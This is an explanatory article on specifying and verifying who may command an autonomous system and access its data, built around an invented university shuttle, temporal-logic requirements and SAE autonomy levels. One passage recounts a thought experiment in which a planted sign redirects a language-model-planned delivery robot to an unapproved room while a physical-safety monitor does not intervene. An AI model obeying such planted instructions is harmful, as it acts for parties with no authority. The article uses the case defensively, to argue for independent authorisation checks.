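# Who may control an autonomous system and who may access its data: writing and verifying the requirements

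## What does it mean to require that only certain parties control a system or see its data?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its actions without a person supervising each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones, warehouse robots and software agents that edit files or place orders. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, require that the system make its own decisions and act on them without outside human supervision or control. Under this definition, a robot that a person steers remotely is not autonomous, but a robot that plans its own path to a goal set by a remote controller has some autonomy. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, use a looser definition that includes people in the system along with the software and machines,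 and allows a little supervision. The looser definition is more useful for questions of access because nearly every autonomous system in service has people around it who can instruct it, stop it or look through its cameras.

In an ordinary car, the person in the driver's seat with the key is in control. A driverless vehicle takes commands over radio links, sometimes from several places at once, and collects far more data. Its designers therefore have to write down who may command which functions, and in which circumstances, and who may read or alter the data it records.

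A *principal* is any person, organisation, device or program that can ask the system to do something or to release data. *Control authority* is a principal's right to have its commands executed, for stated functions and under stated conditions. Authority can be divided by function, as in a taxi, where the passenger may choose the destination but may not steer. The *holder of control* is the principal whose driving, flying or motion commands the system is executing now. None of these definitions depends directly on the system's level of autonomy, which is how much of the task it does alone.

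### A campus shuttle and its seven principals

In an invented example, a university runs a driverless shuttle on a two-kilometre loop between a car park and its lecture halls. The shuttle seats eight, crosses one public road and carries an attendant. Seven principals interact with it during normal operation.

| Principal | Wants or needs to do | Wants or needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steer, accelerate and brake along the route | Position, speed, sensor readings, state of the brakes |
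| On-board attendant | Stop the shuttle, open the doors, creep around an obstacle with a hand controller | Why the shuttle has stopped |
| Remote operator | Advise the software when it is stuck; sometimes drive from a desk | Live video, speed, delay on the radio link |
| Fleet manager | Change the timetable, recall the shuttle to the depot | Location, battery charge, incident reports |
| Maintenance technician | Run brake tests, reset faults, move the shuttle inside the workshop | Fault logs and wear |
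| Manufacturer | Install new software, switch off a defective function | Recordings of near misses from every shuttle it has sold |
| Passenger | Pick a stop, open the door, halt the shuttle in an emergency | Arrival time, and who is watching the cabin camera |

Several of these wishes conflict. The manufacturer wants recordings of near misses, but those recordings show passengers' faces. The technician has to turn the wheels with the door interlock off, which nobody should be able to do with people on board. The requirement must therefore name the technician and limit this authority to when the shuttle is empty and in the workshop.

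Emergency workers may need to direct the shuttle even though they are not on the list of authorized parties. If a police officer waves the shuttle away from a burning building, it should obey, even though the officer has no account with the university and no time to get one. Under a proposal to amend United Nations guidance on automated driving, listed in the GlobalAutoRegs document register, driving systems should detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents. A manufacturer may meet this duty through remote intervention or by letting the agent drive. However, a shuttle that obeys hand signals could also be misled by a prankster in a yellow jacket.

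### Programs count as principals

A rule that names only people leaves out much of what can control the vehicle. The driving software issues steering and braking commands many times a second. An emergency-braking function, usually a separate and much simpler program, can override the driving software or a human driver to stop the vehicle. A fleet server can send a new destination. An update service can replace the driving software, which arguably gives it more power than any of the others. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for authorising robot missions, defines the principal who signs a robot's orders as an entity that may be a human user, a hospital's task-management service or an industrial scheduler.

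The shuttle's table treats the fleet server's commands as the fleet manager's and the update service's commands as the manufacturer's, and it groups emergency braking with the driving software. This simplification holds only while each program follows its owner's instructions. An intruder in the fleet server can send the shuttle to the depot without the fleet manager's knowledge. The server therefore needs its own permissions, narrower than the fleet manager's. For example, it may be allowed to set a destination from the approved list but never to steer.

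Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, examined an update link of this kind in 2025. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how it took two ordinary city buses, neither of them driverless, into a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. The three-year-old Dutch VDL bus could not receive software over the air. The new Chinese Yutong bus could, and its manufacturer had access over a mobile network to the control system for battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that nobody could drive the bus remotely (Fortune, 2025), but that the manufacturer could in theory stop it or make it inoperable. The chain also included another company, whose update platform had Yutong among its clients. Experts found vulnerabilities in that platform, which have since been repaired.

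### Able, permitted, responsible

Yutong's answer to Ruter combines a claim about permission with a claim about ability. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company stated that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval. That could be true even if the manufacturer can stop the bus. Yutong also stated that the updates do not affect vehicle control and that a remote shutdown is technically impossible, which directly contradicts Ruter.

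The dispute continues. The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, from November 2026, mentions an audit commissioned by the Danish transit agency Movia, in which Yutong scored top marks on several benchmarks, including update management, and a Norwegian proposal of August 2026 to limit public bus purchases from countries with which Norway has no formal security pact. Good marks for managing updates are stronger evidence that a company follows its permissions than of what someone who ignored them would be able to do through the link. Ruter set out to limit that ability by isolating the bus's critical functions from the outside world when necessary, and by delaying incoming signals so that its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus.

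Conversely, a remote operator may be authorized to drive the shuttle but unable to do so because the radio link has dropped.

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, treat ability, authority, control and responsibility as distinct concepts. They propose that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. In their cockpit example, the co-pilot may be flying the aircraft, but the captain can take over at any time and will usually share the blame if the less experienced co-pilot causes an accident.

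NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a harder case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash. Remote assistance means that a distant person gives advice or permission while the automated system keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the distant person steers, accelerates and brakes.

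The agent was able to answer and, according to everything in that report, had permission to. It is much less clear who is responsible. One could blame the agent, Waymo for the way it designed the prompt, or the software, which had interpreted the scene correctly but resumed driving after a one-word wrong answer. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the report. Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, and in November 2026 federal regulators were still examining whether the fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A good access log would record who answered, from where and with what right. Investigators need those facts, but can't determine who is to blame from them alone.

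### Requirements and mechanisms

A *requirement* is a statement of what must hold, and a *mechanism* is whatever makes it hold. For example, "Only the remote operator on duty may drive the shuttle from a distance" is a requirement. The login, the certificate on the operator's desk computer and the lock on the control-room door are mechanisms. Access-control mechanisms include physical controls and management procedures as well as hardware and software, according to a definition in the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

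People who write purchase contracts often confuse requirements with mechanisms. For example, "The control link shall use encryption" specifies a mechanism rather than who may control the system. Even a flawlessly encrypted link will carry commands from an operator the university dismissed last week if nobody has revoked the operator's credentials.

*Verification* is checking that the system meets its stated requirements. For the shuttle, a tester logs in with the credentials of an off-duty operator, tries to drive, and checks that the system refuses. *Validation* is checking that the requirements are the right ones for the people who depend on the system. Suppose the operator on duty has fainted and the shuttle is stopped on a public road. The system passed verification, but it now prevents a competent off-duty colleague from moving the shuttle because the requirement itself is wrong.

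Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that every technique for showing that a system deserves trust, from testing to mathematical proof to monitoring in service, needs a specification to check against. As an example of how hard it is to write one, they cite the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Human learners pick up what this means with practice, but a machine needs a far more exact specification, which engineers often write in formal notation. Access rules contain equally vague phrases, such as "authorised personnel", "in an emergency" and "where necessary".

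### Safe is one property, authorised is another

A *functional safety requirement* prevents or limits harm from faults and malfunctions. For the shuttle, one might read: if the main brake circuit fails, the second circuit shall stop the vehicle within ten metres. Carmakers work to ISO 26262, which is an adaptation for road vehicles of the general functional safety standard IEC 61508. Other safety requirements cover harm without any fault, as when a sound system misjudges a scene. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN vehicle standards forum adopted in June 2026 according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), are an example. The law firm Sidley quotes a provision from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. (A companion regulation counts as adopted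 unless objections within a six-month period prevent it, under a notice from the United Nations (2026) about a draft received on 28 July.)

The provision covers what the vehicle does, no matter who gave the order. An authorisation requirement covers only who gave the order, so a system can meet either one and fail the other.

In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove the car over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 a remote operator drove another Austin robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek (2026) took both accounts from Tesla's crash reports to the federal government. It also reported a third crash,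 in Houston, the first for which Tesla listed a remote driver as the operator type. The accounts describe Tesla's own operators doing their job, with no sign of an intruder, so even a perfect access check would have allowed their commands.

Chepuri and Srivastava describe the opposite case in a thought experiment. A delivery robot has orders to take a package from Desk A to Room 101. Someone puts up a sign saying that the destination is now Room 103, and the language model that plans the robot's route follows it. The robot reaches Room 103 without touching anything or breaking a speed limit, so a monitor that checks for collisions and excessive force does not intervene, and the package ends up in a room that nobody with authority approved. The same goes for a robot that photographs a restricted office instead of a public corridor, because the camera action is the same in both places and physically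 harmless.

Some unauthorised commands are also safety hazards and can go on the same list as a burst tyre. An intruder who brakes the shuttle hard on the public road, for example, violates both the safety requirements and the requirements on who may control it. But a hazard list would not include an unauthorised command that only sends a harmless package to the wrong room. Engineers can estimate how often a brake valve fails from test hours and service records, but a failure rate is a poor guide to intrusions, because an intruder chooses when and where to attack. Chepuri and Srivastava propose running two independent checks and executing an action only if it passes both. This seems right, though it does not stop an authorised order that the safety check wrongly judges harmless.

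### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*Security objective*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names three objectives for information security, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access. These definitions were developed for records and computers, but they also apply to vehicles because a command to a vehicle is information, although the relative importance of the three objectives changes.

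For the shuttle's data, confidentiality mostly concerns the cabin camera and the record of who rode where. Integrity means nobody has altered the position reading or the log of who was driving. Availability means the remote operator has live video when taking over, since video that arrives two seconds late may be worse than none.

Confidentiality usually matters least for commands, although a pick-up order does reveal where a passenger is about to be. Integrity matters a great deal, and it requires more than unaltered wording. If somebody records a genuine "depart" command and replays it the next day, the wording is intact but the command is false. Availability is the property most closely tied to the safety of commands, because a stop command that fails to get through is useless. An attacker can also target availability without endangering anyone, for instance by feeding a robot false warnings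 so that it never moves.

In these terms, the Oslo test had a good result for confidentiality, at least for video, because the buses' cameras had no internet connection. The open question was availability, meaning whether a distant company could take the bus out of service.

Control of a system also depends on its data. Anyone who can falsify the shuttle's position reading can make the driving software turn the wheel, even without authority to control the shuttle. A requirement that restricts commands but not changes to the sensor data therefore does little to limit who can control the shuttle.

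The definition of confidentiality depends on the word "authorised", but no standard lists who is authorised. The university has to write that list and decide whether the attendant may watch the cabin recording afterwards, whether the manufacturer may see faces, and whether the fleet manager may still recall the shuttle when passengers are on board.

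## How is such a requirement written so that it can be checked?

Suppose the university has decided who is authorised and puts this sentence into its purchase contract: "The shuttle shall be protected against unauthorised control." No test can decide whether a shuttle satisfies this requirement, because it doesn't define what counts as control, what an attacker can do or how much protection is enough. If a tester tried ten attacks and all of them failed, the university would know only that those ten attacks don't work. If an eleventh succeeded, the supplier could still dispute the result. It could argue that the tester only opened the doors, which it never counted as control, or that the tester used a stolen key, when it had promised protection only against people without one.

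For a requirement to be checkable, both sides must agree beforehand on what observation would show that it was broken. For example, they might agree that the shuttle fails if a remote operator logs in while off shift and the shuttle obeys that person's steering command. This rule is crude, but a tester can try it.

### From asset to evaluation task

*Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, by Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, derives such requirements in steps. They wrote it for PRISSMA, a French research project on automated road transport that ran from April 2021 to April 2024. They begin with the *assets*, which are the data and functions worth protecting, and list the threats to each component and the people who might carry them out. An *objective* then specifies what the component must withstand, a *requirement* specifies what it must do to withstand it, and an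 *evaluation task* is the work an evaluator does to check that the component meets the requirement.

One component is the on-board unit, which exchanges messages with roadside equipment and other vehicles. Its assets include the remote-control function. One threat is that an attacker could record messages and replay them, and the objective is to protect against this. The requirement is that the unit have mechanisms to defeat replay, such as checking a message's time stamp or whether it has already received exactly the same message. The evaluator reads the design documents to see whether anyone could bypass these mechanisms, runs functional tests, reviews the cryptography, and finally tries to break in with limited time and equipment.

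The method works much less well for the remote control centre, from which staff can control vehicles. Bannour and colleagues treat it as a kind of central station, and their objective for central stations is that they "shall resist to the various existing internet attacks". The objective for the complete transport system repeats this wording but still has the developers' premises as its subject, apparently through a copying error. An evaluator has no specific attack to try when the objective would fit any computer system.

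Bannour and colleagues are vague because such a centre may run hundreds of computers whose software changes daily, and nobody could list every attack on it. They therefore prescribe regular audits under ISO 27001, a standard for how an organisation manages information security. An audit can establish that the centre has a procedure for cancelling the logins of people who leave, but not what the vehicle does when a steering command arrives under a cancelled login. A tester can find that out with one login and one vehicle, however many computers the centre has.

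The rules for communicating stations, including central ones, are easier to check. Users must identify themselves before any action. Each failed login must lengthen the wait before the next attempt. The log must include failed signature checks, login attempts, configuration changes and software updates.

Bannour and colleagues deliberately prescribe mechanisms in some of these rules. If suppliers may meet an objective however they like, evaluators have to invent new tests for every product, and nobody can compare the results. But a fixed mechanism can shut out a supplier with a better one. The university could set out who may do what in one document and the mechanisms that the evaluator will test in another.

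### Who may do what

The university also needs to record who is authorised for what. It can use an *access matrix*, the model that Lampson (1971) introduced in *Protection* and from which most later ones descend. The matrix has a row for each principal and a column for each thing to protect, and each cell lists the operations that the principal may perform on that thing. With seven principals and columns for driving, doors, timetable, software, cabin video and fault logs, the shuttle's matrix has 42 cells. The cell for the passenger and driving contains only "request a stop". Filling in the matrix forces the university to decide about pairs that nobody had considered, such as the maintenance technician and the cabin video.

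A matrix that lists people by name goes out of date whenever someone joins or leaves. *Role-based access control* puts roles between people and permissions. *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (2016) gives the simplest version as a formula:

`auth(u, p) = ∃r : (u, r) ∈ UR ∧ (r, p) ∈ PA`

Here UR lists each user's roles, and PA lists each role's permissions. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∈ means "is in" and ∧ means "and". User u may therefore use permission p if u has some role r that carries p. When the university hires another remote operator, it adds one entry to UR and changes nothing else.

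The formula doesn't include time, place or speed, so a remote operator who is off duty at home has the same permissions as one on duty, and an attendant who may open the doors may do so even when the vehicle is moving at 20 km/h. The university could create a separate role for each combination of circumstances, but four yes-or-no circumstances would turn one role into sixteen.

*Attribute-based access control* avoids this by including the circumstances in the rule. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for NIST, define it as a method that decides each request from attributes of the requester, the resource, the operation and, in some cases, the environment. A rule for the doors might permit opening if the requester is the attendant, the speed is zero and the shuttle is at a stop.

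A vehicle needs rules of this kind because the same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the vehicle is doing. Releasing the brake is routine on a level workshop floor, but may not be on a slope with eight people on board. A valid login from a machine is not enough to justify a command either. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) points out that a device's credential identifies the device but does not establish whether it runs approved software, where it is, what its current job is or whether it may perform the requested action.

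Designers often combine roles with conditions. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (2023) describes how administrators of Google's cloud service assign people to roles and can attach a logical condition to each assignment. For the shuttle, the role might be "remote operator" and the condition "on shift". The complete set of such rules is the *access-control policy*. Every request must go through the *enforcement point*, the component that applies the policy.

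Job titles are a poor guide to what somebody can make a machine do. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that hand part of their control to remote computers, argues that designers should tie roles to physical consequences. In its examples, a monitoring user may view live data but not issue commands, an engineer may upload new control software but not approve its use, and an operator may trigger an emergency fallback but not change the code that runs in the cloud. For the shuttle, this suggests splitting the manufacturer's row in the matrix. The person who writes an update and the person who releases it to a shuttle in service should have different roles, since an update can change everything the driving software does.

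The matrix also needs a column for the right to supply data on which the driving software acts, because false sensor data can steer the shuttle as effectively as a command. Lotto and colleagues therefore distinguish the right to see data, the right to let data influence automatic control, and the right to command. They tried this on a standard model of a power grid under attack from false measurements. Staff can still see a suspect sensor's readings while the automatic controller gives them less influence or none. Lotto and colleagues do not claim that this makes control consistently better, and they found that taking away command authority can itself have physical consequences.

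### Six requirements for the shuttle

Once the university has identified its assets, threats and permissions, it can replace its one vague sentence with six requirements. In these requirements, a *takeover* is a change in who holds control, whether or not the previous holder agrees.

- R1. At most one principal holds control at any time.
- R2. The shuttle executes a driving command only if the holder of control sent it.
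- R3. In service, only the attendant or an on-shift remote operator may take over from the driving software.
- R4. When a passenger requests a stop, the shuttle begins a controlled stop within one second, and no remote party can cancel it.
- R5. A principal can read cabin video only for a named purpose, such as investigating an incident.
- R6. The shuttle logs every takeover and every access to data in a record that no operating role can alter.

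Each requirement addresses a threat. R1 covers the case where an attendant and a remote operator both believe they are driving, which can happen without an attacker. R2 deals with forged commands, and R3 with staff who use a valid login when they are off duty. R4 protects passengers from whoever is at the remote desk, including an intruder. R5 is aimed mostly at curious employees, and R6 at anyone who misuses the shuttle and then wants to remove the evidence.

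R6 is stricter than the corresponding PRISSMA rule. Bannour and colleagues define an optional auditor role whose holder may configure, read and also modify the audit records. R6 would allow this only if "operating role" excludes the auditor, and a small university might well give both jobs to the same person. It would be safer to let the auditor read the record and let nobody change it. Ali and colleagues recommend that the record contain whatever investigators need to reconstruct a physical outcome, including the software version, human approvals, security alerts and the moment when a fallback started. The shuttle's record should also contain refused requests, since a string of them is often the first sign of an attack.

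### Putting R1, R2 and R4 into temporal logic

Plain English still leaves gaps in these requirements, and engineers can find some of them by translating the sentences into *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time. Its formulas describe a *run* (or trace), the sequence of states the system passes through. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reviews the notation and its uses. The main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). Some authors write G as a square and F as a diamond. The notation also uses the symbols of ordinary logic, ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then").

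R1 becomes:

`G ¬(holds(p) ∧ holds(q))`, for every two different principals p and q

In words, p and q never both hold control. With seven principals there are 21 such pairs. A tester must be able to observe whether holds(p) is true, so suppose the vehicle computer keeps a register of who holds control, and holds(p) is true when p is in it. R1 allows the register to be empty, so if the university wants someone in the register whenever the shuttle is moving, it has to add a separate requirement.

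R2 becomes:

`G(executed(c) → sender(c) = holder)`

Here c is any driving command, executed(c) is true at the moment the shuttle carries it out, sender(c) is the principal who sent it, and holder is the principal named in the register. R2 requires that whenever the shuttle executes a driving command, the sender is the holder, so the shuttle's behaviour must match its own record of who is in charge. Without the register, R2 would be true by definition, because the holder of control is defined as the principal whose driving commands the system is executing.

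The formula also compares sender and holder at the moment of execution, a detail that the English sentence leaves open. Suppose the attendant sends a command, the remote operator takes over a fifth of a second later, and the shuttle then executes the command. This counts as a violation because the attendant is no longer the holder. But if an attacker replays one of the attendant's old commands while the attendant is in control, the formula is satisfied, since the attendant did once send it. R2 therefore needs to be paired with replay protection of the PRISSMA kind.

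The direction of the arrow matters too. R2 does not require the shuttle to execute every command from the holder. A shuttle that ignores all commands and never moves would satisfy R1, R2 and R3 perfectly. Computer scientists call requirements like these safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens, which is a different sense of "safety" from an engineer's. R4 requires something to happen, so it takes a different form:

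`G(request → F[0,1] (stopping U[0,10] (standstill ∨ local_cancel)))`

The numbers in square brackets are seconds. Whenever a passenger makes a request, the shuttle must be in a controlled stop within one second and stay in it until it stands still or someone on board cancels. One of these must happen within ten more seconds. Basic temporal logic counts steps, not seconds, but Sogokon and colleagues describe extensions, such as metric temporal logic, that add time limits.

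The time limits make R4 testable. The common specification pattern G(P → F Q), "every request eventually leads to a stop", has no time limit, so no finite test can refute it. A shuttle that has not stopped after an hour might still stop later. The "until" part of the formula requires the stop to continue, whatever anyone sends from outside. If R4 only banned remote cancel commands, a remote operator could defeat it by sending "accelerate" instead.

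The European Train Control System has a similar rule. A train that trips must brake, and must keep braking until it is at a standstill and the driver has acknowledged the trip. R4 doesn't require an acknowledgement, so a remote operator could drive off again as soon as the shuttle stops. The university might want to copy the railway rule.

Writing the two formulas side by side also reveals a conflict. When a remote operator holds control and a passenger presses the stop button, the braking command comes from the shuttle's own stop function, which does not hold control. If this counts as a driving command, R2 prohibits it even though R4 requires it. The simplest repair is to exempt from R2 a small program that can only brake to a standstill. The drawback is that anyone who can trigger that program can halt the shuttle without holding control.

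Some requirements cannot be written in linear temporal logic, the notation used so far. For example, the university may want the attendant to be able to take over at any time, whether or not the attendant ever does. Linear temporal logic describes what happens along a run, so it cannot express that a possibility always stays open. Sogokon and colleagues show how a related logic can express this by also describing the branches that a run might have taken.

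### Why R5 may need a comparison of runs

R1 to R4 are *trace properties*, meaning that an evaluator can check them one run at a time. The evaluator can prove a violation from a single bad run but cannot rule one out from a hundred good runs. R5 can also be a trace property if it only concerns people who open the video. The evaluator then checks the log for anyone who opened the video without a permitted purpose.

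People can learn what a video shows without opening it. Suppose a university shuttle's driving software uses the cabin camera to check that everyone is seated before it departs, and the university shows the shuttle's position on a public map. When a passenger with a walking frame is on board, the shuttle waits longer at the stop. Someone who knows her and watches the map can work out when she travels.

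No single run reveals this leak, because a forty-second wait might have many causes. An evaluator has to compare two runs that are alike in everything except what the camera sees:

for all runs t₁ and t₂: `same_except_video(t₁, t₂) → public_view(t₁) = public_view(t₂)`

If the map differs between the two runs, information has flowed from the video to the public. A requirement of this kind is an *information-flow property*, meaning that secret data must not influence what an unauthorised observer can see. It belongs to a wider class called hyperproperties, which concern sets of runs. Sogokon and colleagues give a simpler example from robotics. One run shows whether a robot reached its destination, but checking whether it took the shortest possible route requires comparing that run with the others.

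The shuttle would fail the strict version because the university wants it to wait until people are seated. The university could make the map less precise, for instance by showing only rounded arrival times, or it could list departure times as a permitted leak. It has to decide before anyone tests R5. Otherwise, the evaluator will report a leak that the university has already accepted, or miss one that it hasn't.

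### What each requirement takes for granted

Any of the six can fail in practice even though its check passes, if the check relies on a false assumption. The most important of these assumptions make up the *threat model*, which states what an attacker can do, know and reach. For the shuttle, the threat model might be that an attacker can listen to, record, block and send radio messages, can ride as a passenger and may once have worked for the university, but cannot open the locked computer compartment. Under this threat model, R4 is achievable, because the stop button's wiring runs inside the vehicle and blocking the radio does not affect it. If the attacker could also cut wires, no supplier could honestly promise R4.

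| Requirement | Relies on | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | One register that every component uses | After a radio dropout, the remote desk and the vehicle show different holders |
| R2 | Keys that only their owners can use, and replay protection | A thief sends commands from the attendant's hand controller |
| R3 | A current shift roster and a correct clock | Someone sets the clock back, and yesterday's operator is on shift again |
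| R4 | A working button, clock and speed sensor | The sensor sticks at zero, and the stop ends while the shuttle is still rolling |
| R5 | Honest statements of purpose, and a full list of what outsiders can see | An employee types "incident" out of curiosity |
| R6 | Every request passing the enforcement point | A technician copies the disk directly and leaves no entry in the log |

Rules that depend on the vehicle's state assume that the reported state is correct. If the doors open only at zero speed, an attacker has a reason to falsify the speed. The shuttle may also have to apply its rules using stored information when it has no connection to the university. Lotto and colleagues recommend that stored permissions expire after a fixed time and that administrators have an explicit way to cancel them. A short expiry time limits what a dismissed operator can do, but it also locks out legitimate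 operators sooner when the network is down. Exceptions for emergencies also need their own rules.

### Is it too early for formulas?

Abeywickrama and colleagues postpone formal notation until the field better understands what a trustworthy system requires. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. They added that most standards offered little on autonomy or uncertainty.

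A formula looks exact even when the people who wrote it have misunderstood the need. R3 is easy to formalise, but a system that satisfied the formula would still lock out the off-shift colleague when the operator on duty has fainted, and the notation would not reveal this problem. Some rules cannot be formalised at all, such as regulations that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, an example given by Sogokon and colleagues. Even a clear sentence can produce an ugly formula, as in this notorious case: "Between the call and the opening of its doors, the lift may arrive at the floor at most twice."

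Parts of the job are feasible now, and Fisher and colleagues propose a process for deriving properties to verify. Sogokon and colleagues describe how Webster and colleagues worked with the British Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. Translating all of them would be impractical, so the team picked three passages and checked a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system against them. One was an access rule that an aircraft shall not taxi without permission. Engineers have also used formal methods to design a driverless airport shuttle. One of the main obstacles in that line of work was that the ordinary written requirements were bad or missing, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to require.

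Tools can do some of the translation. NASA's FRET lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English with an exact meaning and then turns them into temporal logic. Bannour and colleagues recommend MAAT REQ, which translates structured text into a mathematical model and can detect some inconsistencies between requirements.

The better argument for formalising access rules early is that somebody will have to do it anyway. The enforcement point must permit or deny each request, so somebody has to define "on shift" and "remote party" exactly before the shuttle can run. If the university does not define them in the requirement, a programmer will define them in the code, where the university is unlikely to look. This argument applies to R1 through R4 and to most of R6. The sceptics have a stronger case on R5, since no formula can determine whether the person who typed "incident investigation"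 is really investigating an incident.

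## How do levels of autonomy bear on who may take control?

R3 allows only the attendant or an on-shift remote operator to take over from the driving software. A level of autonomy describes how a system and people divide a task. It doesn't give anyone permission to do anything, and a higher level doesn't in itself reduce people's right to intervene. A shorter contract that specified only a "Level 4" shuttle, as a supplier might suggest, would therefore not settle who may take over.

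### What the scales measure

The best-known scale for road vehicles is J3016, from the engineering society SAE International. It rests on two terms. The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and reacting to what happens there. Choosing the destination is not part of it. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated feature can do its job, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The six levels are:

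- Level 0: a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls the speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the system does both, while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes at once.
- Level 3: the system performs the whole driving task within its domain, and a *fallback user* must be ready to take over when the system asks.
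- Level 4: the system performs the whole task within its domain and also copes with failures, usually by stopping, without relying on anyone.
- Level 5: the same as Level 4, but anywhere a human driver could manage.

J3016 describes what happens when a user asks the system to disengage, which is the closest it comes to a rule on takeovers. At Level 3 the system disengages immediately, whereas at Level 4 it may delay. This description covers the timing of a takeover but doesn't specify who may ask for one.

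Fisher and colleagues use seven grades: no autonomy, low autonomy, assistance systems, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. These roughly follow SAE's six, but "low" has no SAE counterpart. A system with low autonomy does a straightforward task entirely alone, with nobody poised to take over. The shuttle's doors would have low autonomy if they opened and closed by themselves at stops. At the next grade up, assistance systems, the operator must be ready to take back control at any time. Moving up the scale can therefore increase the need for a person on standby, so human control authority doesn't shrink steadily as the grade rises.

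STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for drone control stations, grades what a station can receive from a drone or command it to do, rather than the drone's autonomy. At level 1 the station receives the drone's data indirectly, and at level 2 it receives them directly. At level 3 it also controls the payload, usually a camera. At level 4 it flies the drone except for launch and recovery, and at level 5 it does those too.

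This scale is much closer to an access matrix than SAE's is. One drone can serve an infantry unit that watches the video at level 2, an intelligence officer who turns the camera at level 3 and a pilot who flies at level 4. The level doesn't indicate how much of the flying the drone does for itself, since a pilot at level 4 might hold the stick or might upload a route for the drone to follow. It is also still a grade of ability, so if two stations can both fly the aircraft, somebody has to decide which of them does.

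### The shuttle at each level

The table shows how the university might fill in the permissions if it bought the shuttle at each of SAE's levels.

| SAE level | Who performs the driving | Who must be ready | Who may take over | Who may only advise or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attendant | Nobody else | A second qualified attendant | Remote operator advises; passenger stops |
| 1 | Attendant steers, software controls speed | Attendant, continuously | Attendant | Remote operator advises; passenger stops |
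| 2 | Software steers and controls speed, attendant watches the road | Attendant, at once | Attendant | Remote operator advises; passenger stops |
| 3 | Software, in set conditions | Attendant, when asked | Attendant or on-shift remote operator | Fleet manager advises; passenger stops; manufacturer disables a faulty feature |
| 4 | Software, on the loop | Nobody | Attendant or on-shift remote operator | As at Level 3 |
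| 5 | Software, anywhere | Nobody | Attendant or on-shift remote operator | As at Level 3 |

SAE's definitions determine who drives and who must be ready to take over. The university chose who may take over, advise or stop. A second university could buy an identical Level 4 shuttle, remove the hand controller and let nobody on board drive. Its shuttle would still be Level 4, even though its rules would prohibit a takeover that the first university allows.

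A level can also change during a trip, because SAE assigns levels to the feature in use rather than to the vehicle. The shuttle runs at Level 4 on the loop, but if heavy snow takes it outside its operational design domain and the attendant drives it home, it is at Level 0 for that stretch. Permissions that depend on the level are therefore risky. If the contract allows "whoever is on board" to drive at Level 0, anyone on board who can switch the automation off can get control by doing so.

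You also can't infer much from a level about how far people outside the vehicle can control it. Waymo's agent in Michigan couldn't steer the car, whereas Tesla's remote operators in Austin could. A passenger who knew only the level of the automated feature couldn't tell which arrangement applied.

### What a level does tell the engineer

The levels still show which takeover requirements are needed. At Level 2 the attendant must be able to correct the software instantly, without stopping to log in, so the shuttle has to check the attendant's credentials before the trip. At Level 3 the shuttle must be able to detect whether a fallback user is present, request help, and follow a set response if no one answers. At Level 4 it must be able to reach a safe stop without help.

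Levels 1 to 3 imply that a particular person may take control, because the design relies on that person to take over. An access-control policy that refused this person's commands would contradict the design. If the attendant is ill and a student volunteer without permission to drive rides along instead, the shuttle has no fallback user and can't operate at Level 3.

From Level 4 upwards, the level no longer implies that anyone must be able to take over. The list of people who may do so could be empty, and the university chooses whom to include. Each person on the list has credentials that somebody could steal, so a university that buys a Level 4 shuttle should ask what would go wrong without each entry. I think the attendant clearly belongs on the list, because somebody has to get the shuttle around a parked van, but a steering wheel supplied with the remote operator's desk is not a good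 enough reason to give the operator the right to drive.

### Level and scope

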